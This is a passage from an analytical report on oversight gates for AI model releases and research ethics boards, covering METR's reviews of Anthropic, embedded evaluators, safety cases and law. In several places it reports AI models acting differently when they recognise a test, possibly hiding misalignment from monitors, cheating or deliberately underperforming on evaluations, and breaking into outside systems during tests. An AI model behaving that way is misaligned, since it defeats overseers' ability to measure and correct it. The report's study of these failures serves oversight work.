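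Tests of a model's behaviour can have the opposite flaw and pass everything. One cause is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently than it otherwise would. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit. A model may behave no differently after such a remark, and it can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

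The effect on a gate could be large. Suppose dangerous models recognised the stronger test 58 per cent of the time and behaved perfectly whenever they did, while safe models behaved as before. The test would then flag 25 per cent of dangerous models instead of 60, and would become the weaker test in the table.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how reliably the company's alignment assessment would detect a problem, partly because of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

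### Short tests and staff surveys

Time pressure also makes a test less likely to catch a dangerous model. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for 10 business days, enough for a small number of tests, including one of open-ended research. METR relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This was a reasonable way to use two weeks, but most of the new evidence came from the developer, and a problem that takes longer than two weeks to find would not have changed the result.

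When automated tests stop being informative, developers rely on opinion. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research. At first, five answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months with better tools. Anthropic contacted all five. They had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more sceptical on reflection, and the company reported a final count of none out of 16.

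The company may well have cleared up real misunderstandings, but it did not report going back to the 11 who had given the reassuring answer, and some of them could have misread the question too. Following up only the alarming answers can only lower their count, which makes a survey less likely to give a warning when there should be one.

Anthropic's February Risk Report also used a staff survey in arguing that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people's estimates on such questions are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

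On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key areas, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. Much of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, so a review before release could not have used it. METR wanted the company to keep its surveys, since people who use a model every day may notice things that no benchmark measures, but it recommended larger samples, more detailed answer options and different framing.

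METR saw extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. The data did not settle whether those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they had.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

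In October, METR had published a separate review of the August Risk Report's misalignment section, where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe caused by models acting against people's intentions was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, without the much wider access that Anthropic announced for METR staff in October. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

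Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make models act as people intend.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

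In Bayesian terms, the reviewers mostly agreed with Anthropic because the prior risk was low, and the tests added little. This was a sound reason to accept the conclusion in July, but it weakens as models become more capable. If a later model were able to cause a catastrophe, the same test results would be much less reassuring. The reviewers found that Anthropic's methods might have led to the same reassuring conclusion if the risk had been higher. They did not show that any model was misaligned, and they ran no tests of their own.

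### How quickly a result goes out of date

A good test result also loses value while developers build stronger models. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the time horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6)

| Months between choosing the models and getting the result | Growth in time horizon |
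|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times |
| 9 | 5.7 times |
| 12 | 10 times |

By the end of a nine-month study, the best models can therefore handle tasks about 5.7 times as long as the models it tested could. If the tested models could handle tasks that take a person 27 hours, the newer ones could handle tasks of about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

A designer can't use the same factor for biology. METR's measure depends heavily on tasks that a computer can check, and developers can train models intensively on these because every attempt gets an automatic score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's own results were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot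 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

Laboratory biology is even less like software. An experiment may take days to show whether it worked, and cells can die because of a mistake the person never mentioned to the chatbot. The time horizon also describes a model working alone, whereas a novice trying to grow a virus has to do the physical work. A model with a time horizon 5.7 times as long might help that novice no more than its predecessor did, or it might explain the one step the novice kept getting wrong.

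This uncertainty doesn't make old biology results safe to rely on. Progress in software may carry over to the parts of biology that people do at a computer, where AI has already helped novices much more than it has in the laboratory. A designer could tie the expiry date to progress in biology by repeating a short set of biology tests on each new model and treating the older trial as out of date once the scores clearly rise. If scores on those tests reach the maximum, the designer has to fall back on a fixed date.

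### Safety cases and the Nimrod

No single test can settle whether a model is safe, so developers combine many kinds of evidence into one argument that it is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers call this a safety case. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Anthropic organised the misalignment argument in its August Risk Report this way, using eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.

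The structure helps critics identify the exact claim they doubt, but it can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, based on four arguments about its earlier models, its experiments with adversarially designed training, the current models' training, and its alignment assessment. Each argument on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

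Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Passing four independent tests, each as good as the stronger test in the table, would reduce a 5 per cent risk to about 0.3 per cent. But if a shared weakness would make all four miss the same dangerous models, passing them all reduces the risk only to 2.6 per cent, the same as passing one. A model that hides its intentions well could undermine several of Anthropic's arguments at once. Reviewers should therefore ask what single mistake would make several arguments fail together.

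A safety case can also turn into paperwork. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash.

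The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they used the safety case to document a conclusion they had already reached. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, but the Ministry of Defence treated the task as complete. QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser, failed to stop this. The review had become a procedure, since no hazard on the list, however serious, was likely to ground the aircraft.

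Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand, and renamed "risk cases", so that writers would look for danger instead of defending the system. Anthropic's Risk Report has "risk" in its name, but it is 186 pages long. In it, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the misalignment assessment. Claude's criticisms could still be useful, but its approval would mean little, because a model that was hiding its misalignment would approve too.

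A safety case also fails when it describes a different system from the one people are using. In May 2025 Anthropic argued publicly that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard, and the filters on biological weapons were central to that argument. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for the next 11 months the filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with the company's contractors. Contractors are presumably fewer and easier to trace than the public, and Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. A reviewer could have found the gap only by checking whether the filters were running, not by reading the published argument.

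Anthropic did use the August report to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that checking companies' safety arguments is the best use of outside experts for now. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would have investigators form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for evidence on each. This would avoid the Nimrod team's mistake of starting from the answer, but the decider would still need an overall argument to get from the findings to a decision.

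### Checking the test before relying on it

Before a test, each reviewer can write down how likely a safe model is to pass and how likely a dangerous one is. If the two estimates are about the same, the reviewers can skip the test and save the money. Writing down expectations also makes it easier to see when a result is surprising. Hong and colleagues stated the success rates they had planned their laboratory trial around, so readers can see that novices found the tasks far harder than the researchers had expected.

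Catastrophes are too rare to show whether reviewers predict well, but reviewers can also predict precursors. Before a release, for example, each reviewer could estimate the chance that outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within 60 days. After 20 or 30 such predictions, the decider would know whose estimates to trust. Ethics board members could likewise predict how many participants will withdraw from a study or report distress.

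The reviewers also need to agree on a failing result and its consequence before the test begins. For a staff survey, they might decide that the model is over the threshold if at least three of 16 people say it is, and that nobody may change an answer after seeing how the others voted. Under that rule, the five initial answers about Opus 4.6 would have triggered the stronger safeguards. This might have been a false alarm, but Anthropic would have had to argue publicly for an exception instead of resolving the doubt in private conversations with the people who raised it.

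Testers can estimate how often a test catches real problems by trying it on problems they already know about. Anthropic did something like this, perhaps unintentionally, when it widened its search for break-ins by its models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found all four known incidents again. That is encouraging, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, four out of four is also consistent with a search that misses about half of all incidents. The company also knew what those four looked like, which may have made them easier to find. To show at the same confidence level that a search catches at least 90 per cent of incidents, testers would have to plant 29 varied examples and find them all.

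Testers can check for evaluation awareness in a similar way. In its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that it associated with recognising a test. In some cases the model then behaved worse, so the ordinary tests had probably made it look somewhat better than it was. For its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes deliberate underperformance as unlikely, though the review also found many instances of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about whether anything could have made the results misleading. The checklist is useful only if the developer answers it accurately and fully, and it could easily become a formality.

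Someone should have the job of arguing that the model is dangerous, with enough time and access to look for evidence. A board could ask one member to present the best case for refusing a study, which would at least make members compare its risks with its benefits. The role will turn into a ritual if the argument never changes anything, so the decider should answer it in writing and name the evidence that outweighed it. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that outside scientists can judge it. Some of it will have to stay confidential to protect trade secrets, but what is withheld can matter a lot. The examples that Anthropic withheld from its August report made METR's reviewers think less of its monitoring.

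## Deciding who reviews and what an objection can do

METR's reviewers could read those examples only because Anthropic shared them, and Anthropic was free to ignore their conclusions. METR can publish its reasons, but it can't stop a release. An ethics board can stop a study, because under the US Code of Federal Regulations a university's officials may not approve one that the board has rejected, though they may block one that it has approved. Boards deliberate in private, so outsiders rarely learn their reasons.

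### University boards and commercial boards

Most US boards belong to universities. Their members review proposals from colleagues, whose grants help fund the university. Independent boards, which include large commercial ones, charge a fee and don't belong to an institution that runs or sponsors research. They reviewed 25 per cent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit for Congress. Meanwhile the number of independent boards fell, largely through mergers, some of them linked to private equity investment.

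The usual worry about commercial boards is that they may have to refuse their own customers. A sponsor who dislikes one board's answer can take the study to another. Suppose, for illustration, that each board wrongly approves one dangerous study in ten, and that the boards make their mistakes independently. A sponsor who is willing to try three boards then gets a dangerous study approved with probability

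1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

which is nearly three times the risk with a single board. In practice the boards would often spot the same problems, which lowers the figure. But a board that wants repeat business may also be more lenient than it would otherwise be.

University boards have conflicts of interest too. IFP, a US think tank that wants researchers to be able to choose their board, points to the gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999. James Wilson, who led the trial, had a significant financial interest in a company that stood to profit from it. The university had given that company exclusive licences, depended on it for research money and waived parts of the university's conflict-of-interest policy. Most of those overseeing the trial were university faculty. A commercial board would have had no stake in the university's fortunes, but it would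 have had an incentive to keep the client.

IFP also argues that a board that sees hundreds of similar trials becomes faster and more consistent. Since 2018, the National Institutes of Health has required a single board for the multisite studies it funds. In one such trial, of flu vaccines for heart patients, approval took an average of 81 days at sites that accepted a central board's review, compared with 121 at the others, even though some of the accepting sites repeated parts of the review locally. This is decent evidence for central review, but not for commercial boards in particular. IFP's direct comparison is weaker because it sets one independent board's timelines against data from a single veterans' medical centre between 2009 and 2011. Neither comparison shows whether participants were safer.

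Researchers have no formal appeal when their own board refuses or stalls. One team waited two and a half years for permission to study samples already in a biobank, which would normally qualify for a lighter level of review. IFP would let federally funded researchers go to any board that meets the federal rules and protect them from retaliation for doing so. That would have helped this team, but it would also let academics shop for approval. A designer could limit the shopping, and make the change of board work much like an appeal, by requiring the second board to read the first board's reasons and explain in writing why it disagrees.

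### Anthropic's clause on external review

AI developers also choose their reviewers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy guarantees an external review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves so much out of its public version that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and METR already thinks the July models may have passed an earlier warning level. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review even if neither condition is met.

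The terms of a review are fairly strict. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone who works there. They receive an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions are reasonable. But the board doesn't have to wait for their comments, and Risk Reports cover models the company has already deployed, so even a damning review would usually come after the release.

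Anthropic has done more than this minimum by asking METR to review several reports. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability, which would add little burden.

The policy also requires a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic kept its main procedural promises. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could correctly give the company a clean result while it was selling a dangerous model.

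### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have often seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

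Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised this kind of access in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues, and it can't veto what METR publishes.

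Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too many ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

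METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report is some evidence that these ties have not silenced METR. Its lack of authority is a more serious problem. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. Whatever the reason, a company that is free to refuse review can exclude reviewers who find problems.

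OpenAI announced four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

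In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. He considers Goodfire's part close to contract work. Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time.

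| Reviewer | Who chooses it | What it sees | What it can publish | If it objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | The university | The proposal and the researchers' reports | Usually nothing | The study can't start |
| Commercial ethics board | The sponsor or the institution | The proposal and the researchers' reports | Usually nothing | The study can't start unless another board approves it |
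| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | Its findings, with limited redactions | Anthropic decides |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Findings on released models, with redactions | OpenAI decides, but Transluce can go to a board committee |

### Redactions and delays

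Anthropic's Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies then sought significant control over publication because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. The negotiators discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for more than one company at a time. These details come from anonymous sources, but the published terms also give the companies considerable control.

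Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster.

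That is a reasonable concern, and METR could state its main conclusions freely. But the evidence on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research also shows how Anthropic does research, so the most relevant facts will often be the most secret, and readers have to trust METR's judgement of them. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a similar limit, because the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

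OpenAI can ask its assessors to redact material or delay publication. It may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because dangerous behaviour can appear before a model is ready for release. Delays matter too, since a successor may have replaced the model by the time the public reads about its faults.

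Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee had the authority to delay a release. An objection from Transluce could therefore reach someone with the power to act on it, even if OpenAI's managers disagreed. Transluce's terms don't require the committee to respond.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

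Employees often learn about a problem before any outside reviewer does, so a gate also depends on whether they can safely report it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of a "breach of trust". According to SecurityWeek, the company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

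Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI dispute the company's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

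Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what they considered their job. Outsiders can't easily check, because the dispute is about information that OpenAI wants to keep confidential. Even if OpenAI is right about the rule, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator may be more hesitant to approach an evaluator themselves.

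The terms that OpenAI agreed with Apollo five weeks later make such conversations more formal. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. These rules clarify what employees are allowed to do, which may prevent another dispute like the one in October. But an employee who is worried about OpenAI's conduct can't raise the concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

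Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously, lets them choose someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer to receive the report, and promises to protect them from retaliation. This reporting process works only if the violation concerns Anthropic's own policy and someone at the company is willing to act. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff when they report a serious danger, whether to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to deal with it. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators, but legislators could extend it to them.

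### Releases that a review delayed or changed

A gate's power shows in the releases it has altered. The public record contains few clear cases.

| Release | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI, 2019 | OpenAI held back the full model for about nine months | Possible misuse, such as fake news |
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic added ASL-3 safeguards | It could no longer rule out help with weapons |
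| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | OpenAI postponed the release until August | More safety tests, since nobody can recall a model after others have downloaded it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations | The model's hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic, June 2026 | A weaker model answers some requests | Possible misuse |
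| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The US government's order took it offline for more than two weeks | A reported way round the safeguards |

The developer made the decision in every case except the last. None of these cases shows an outside evaluator's objection stopping a release against the developer's wishes. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent testing before release, but it treats this as a supplement to its own testing.

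Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate. A restricted launch may also suit a company that lacks the computing power to serve everyone, and a model too dangerous to sell attracts publicity. Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview has some independent support. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The release of Fable 5 two months later, with stronger safeguards, also suggests that the lack of such safeguards had been the obstacle.

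But the policy had no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic's leaders were using their own judgement. The Opus 4 release is better evidence that a written gate works, because the rule on doubtful cases required the extra safeguards. That rule changed the conditions of the release, but there is no sign that it changed the date. OpenAI's August warning about Astra would belong in the table only if it changed what the company released or when, and an announcement made one day after the finding came too soon to show that.

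A developer could make the effect of its review gate much easier to judge by recording the planned release date and terms before the review begins. Ethics boards already have a comparable record, because their files contain each proposal as submitted and as approved. Without one, a company can attribute a delay to caution when the product wasn't ready.

### What the law checks

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will add when a model crosses a threshold. Developers have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek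 up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but allows 72 hours to report safety incidents.

Both laws mainly enforce the developer's own document and set no limit on how much risk a model may pose. A developer can comply by promising little and keeping its word, but it may have to pay if it promises a lot and falls short, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises modest. The laws still make it harder for a company to drop a safeguard quietly, and they give officials a text to compare with the company's conduct.

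Anthropic keeps its legal promises in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Williams and Freund say it published to meet its statutory obligations. The company states in the RSP that it will use separate documents wherever legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy. A company can be more candid about ambitious goals if missing one doesn't break the law, but this separation also means that the policy with the most public attention may not be the one a court would enforce. For example, the RSP no longer covers cyberattacks, although SB 53 does. The compliance framework is therefore a better place to start when finding out what the law requires of Anthropic before it releases a model like Mythos Preview.

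The European Union comes closer to regulating the risk itself. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, developers define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They also commit to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable by criteria they write themselves.

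Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. An official could therefore challenge a developer's view of what is acceptable. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had broken into outside systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, including such tests. If they are right, the Act doesn't cover harm that happens while a developer is still testing a model, even though it allows the Commission to keep that model off the market.

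A regulator can have the power to stop an AI release without examining the most serious dangers. China already requires approval before release. Under rules from 2023, companies whose public generative AI could influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment. They must show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly address harmful content and security, and would like regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks.

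### Amodei's proposals for a legal gate

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would make several voluntary arrangements mandatory. Leading developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

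Such a law would address part of Gyges's objection, because a developer could no longer end outside evaluation at will. It would also let the government act during training, before a dangerous model exists. But if developers still chose the evaluators, the evaluators would have the same reason as a commercial ethics board to keep the client happy.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, since Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and large companies can afford compliance costs that might keep smaller rivals out. But Amodei is asking for a government power to stop his own company's training, which would be a risky way to gain an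 advantage.

Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that Anthropic's proposals to legislators are too weak. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

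The leaked bill would have let the government block a model only if it could prove that the model was about to cause a catastrophe. That would have been very hard, since even evaluators with access to the company's data often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a drug because its maker has not shown that the drug is safe.

A designer who doesn't want to give evaluators a permanent veto could let them delay a release instead. For example, a written objection from an evaluator could hold up a release for 30 days, and the developer would have to answer it before releasing the model. The release would then go ahead unless a regulator found the answer inadequate, so a mistaken objection could delay a model by a month at most.

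## Counting what the gate costs

If an evaluator's objection turns out to be mistaken, a 30-day hold costs whatever people would have gained from the model in that month. A designer has to set that loss against the harm that correct objections prevent. A gate is worth having if

*p* × *H* × *a* > *D* + *E*

Here *p* is the probability that the activity would cause harm if nobody reviewed it, *H* is the size of the harm, and *a* is the share of the expected harm that the gate averts. *D* is what people lose because the activity starts late, changes for the worse or never happens. *E* is the time and money that applicants and reviewers spend. The terms need a common unit, such as dollars or lives, and choosing one involves ethical judgements.

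Suppose a study has a 1 per cent chance of causing an injury valued at $2 million, so the expected harm is $20,000. If review costs $5,000 in delay and effort, it pays for itself when it averts more than a quarter of that expected harm. Society gains $5,000 if the review averts half of it but loses $3,000 if the review averts only a tenth, even though the forms and the meeting are the same in both cases.

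The averted share is usually the unknown one, because nobody can count the injuries that a review prevented. Timesheets and calendars show much of the effort and delay, and some activities have decent figures on harm, such as the one in 600 participants seriously harmed in Pfizer's phase 1 trials. Part of the review's effect comes before the board meets. The philosopher Alex John London, quoted in Undark's *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say*, finds it hard to imagine that researchers would write the same protocols if no committee were going to read them. But careful researchers would protect people even without a review, and that protection doesn't belong in *a*.

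Even when a committee changes a study, people can disagree about whether it prevented harm. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, recalls an international study whose researchers complained of an overzealous committee in New Zealand. He points out that the committee could equally have been the only one to spot the risks. Boards also provide benefits that have little to do with preventing injuries. People who answered paid research surveys online told Astral Codex Ten that contacting a researcher's board, or just threatening to, often settled a dispute over unpaid work.

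### Deaths from delay

Some critics have tried to estimate *D* in lives. In 2007 Christie and colleagues did so for cancer research in Australia, where about 36,000 people a year were dying of cancer and survival was improving by roughly 1 per cent a year, or 360 lives. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken about two months, a sixth of a year, so they estimated that such delays led to 60 deaths a year.

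The figure of sixty is right only if research produced the whole improvement, all that research went through Australian committees, and two months of review made every result two months late. Some of the improvement must have come from trials in other countries, which no Australian committee could delay, so sixty is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

In 2011 Simon Whitney, who wrote *From Oversight to Overkill*, and the legal scholar Carl Schneider published a more careful method. They applied it to ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in about 17,200 heart attack patients across 16 countries. Patients received one drug, both or neither, and the two together cut deaths over five weeks by 42 per cent. Britain enrolled about 180 patients a month and the United States only about 12.

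| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible US patients | 19,633 a month | 760,000 people in hospital with heart attacks in 1987, of whom 31 per cent could have had the treatment |
| Fall in mortality | 5.6 percentage points | The trial's result |
| Delay | 8 months | How much sooner the trial would have finished if the US had enrolled as many patients a month as Britain |
| Increase in use | 75 percentage points | Use of the treatment rose from under 1 per cent of eligible patients to 76 per cent by 1998 |

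Multiplying these gives about 6,600 deaths. Whitney and Schneider published 6,538, probably because they rounded the inputs only for display. Although doctors take years to adopt a treatment, the final level of use is the right multiplier, because a late result delays the whole adoption curve by eight months.

The delay is the weakest input. Rory Collins, who led the trial, assumed six months, which would reduce the toll to about 4,900. If American doctors had enrolled patients at the British rate per head of population, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, and a delay of that length would put the toll at about 16,300 by the same formula. All these figures assume that no other evidence would have changed doctors' practice in the meantime.

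### What Hunter's reply leaves standing

Hunter argues that Whitney and Schneider blamed regulation for the burden of an ethical duty. Review adds the wait for a committee, but researchers ought to ask for consent whether or not a committee makes them. The alleged delay in ISIS-2 came from the American consent requirements, not the wait for approval, so faster boards would have done little to help.

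But the duty to ask for consent doesn't settle how to ask. British doctors could enrol patients by mentioning that they would be part of some research, which few people would defend today. Harvard's board approved a four-page form for people in the middle of emergency treatment, according to Undark. In an experiment by Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna, which Whitney described to Astral Codex Ten, people who read a short consent form understood the study better and were more likely to realise that the drug might be dangerous. So a shorter form might have protected American patients better and enrolled more of them.

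We can't separate the deaths that this would have prevented from the rest. About 20,000 Americans a month were eligible, but the enrolment figures don't show how many were asked to take part. Some hospitals may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to consent.

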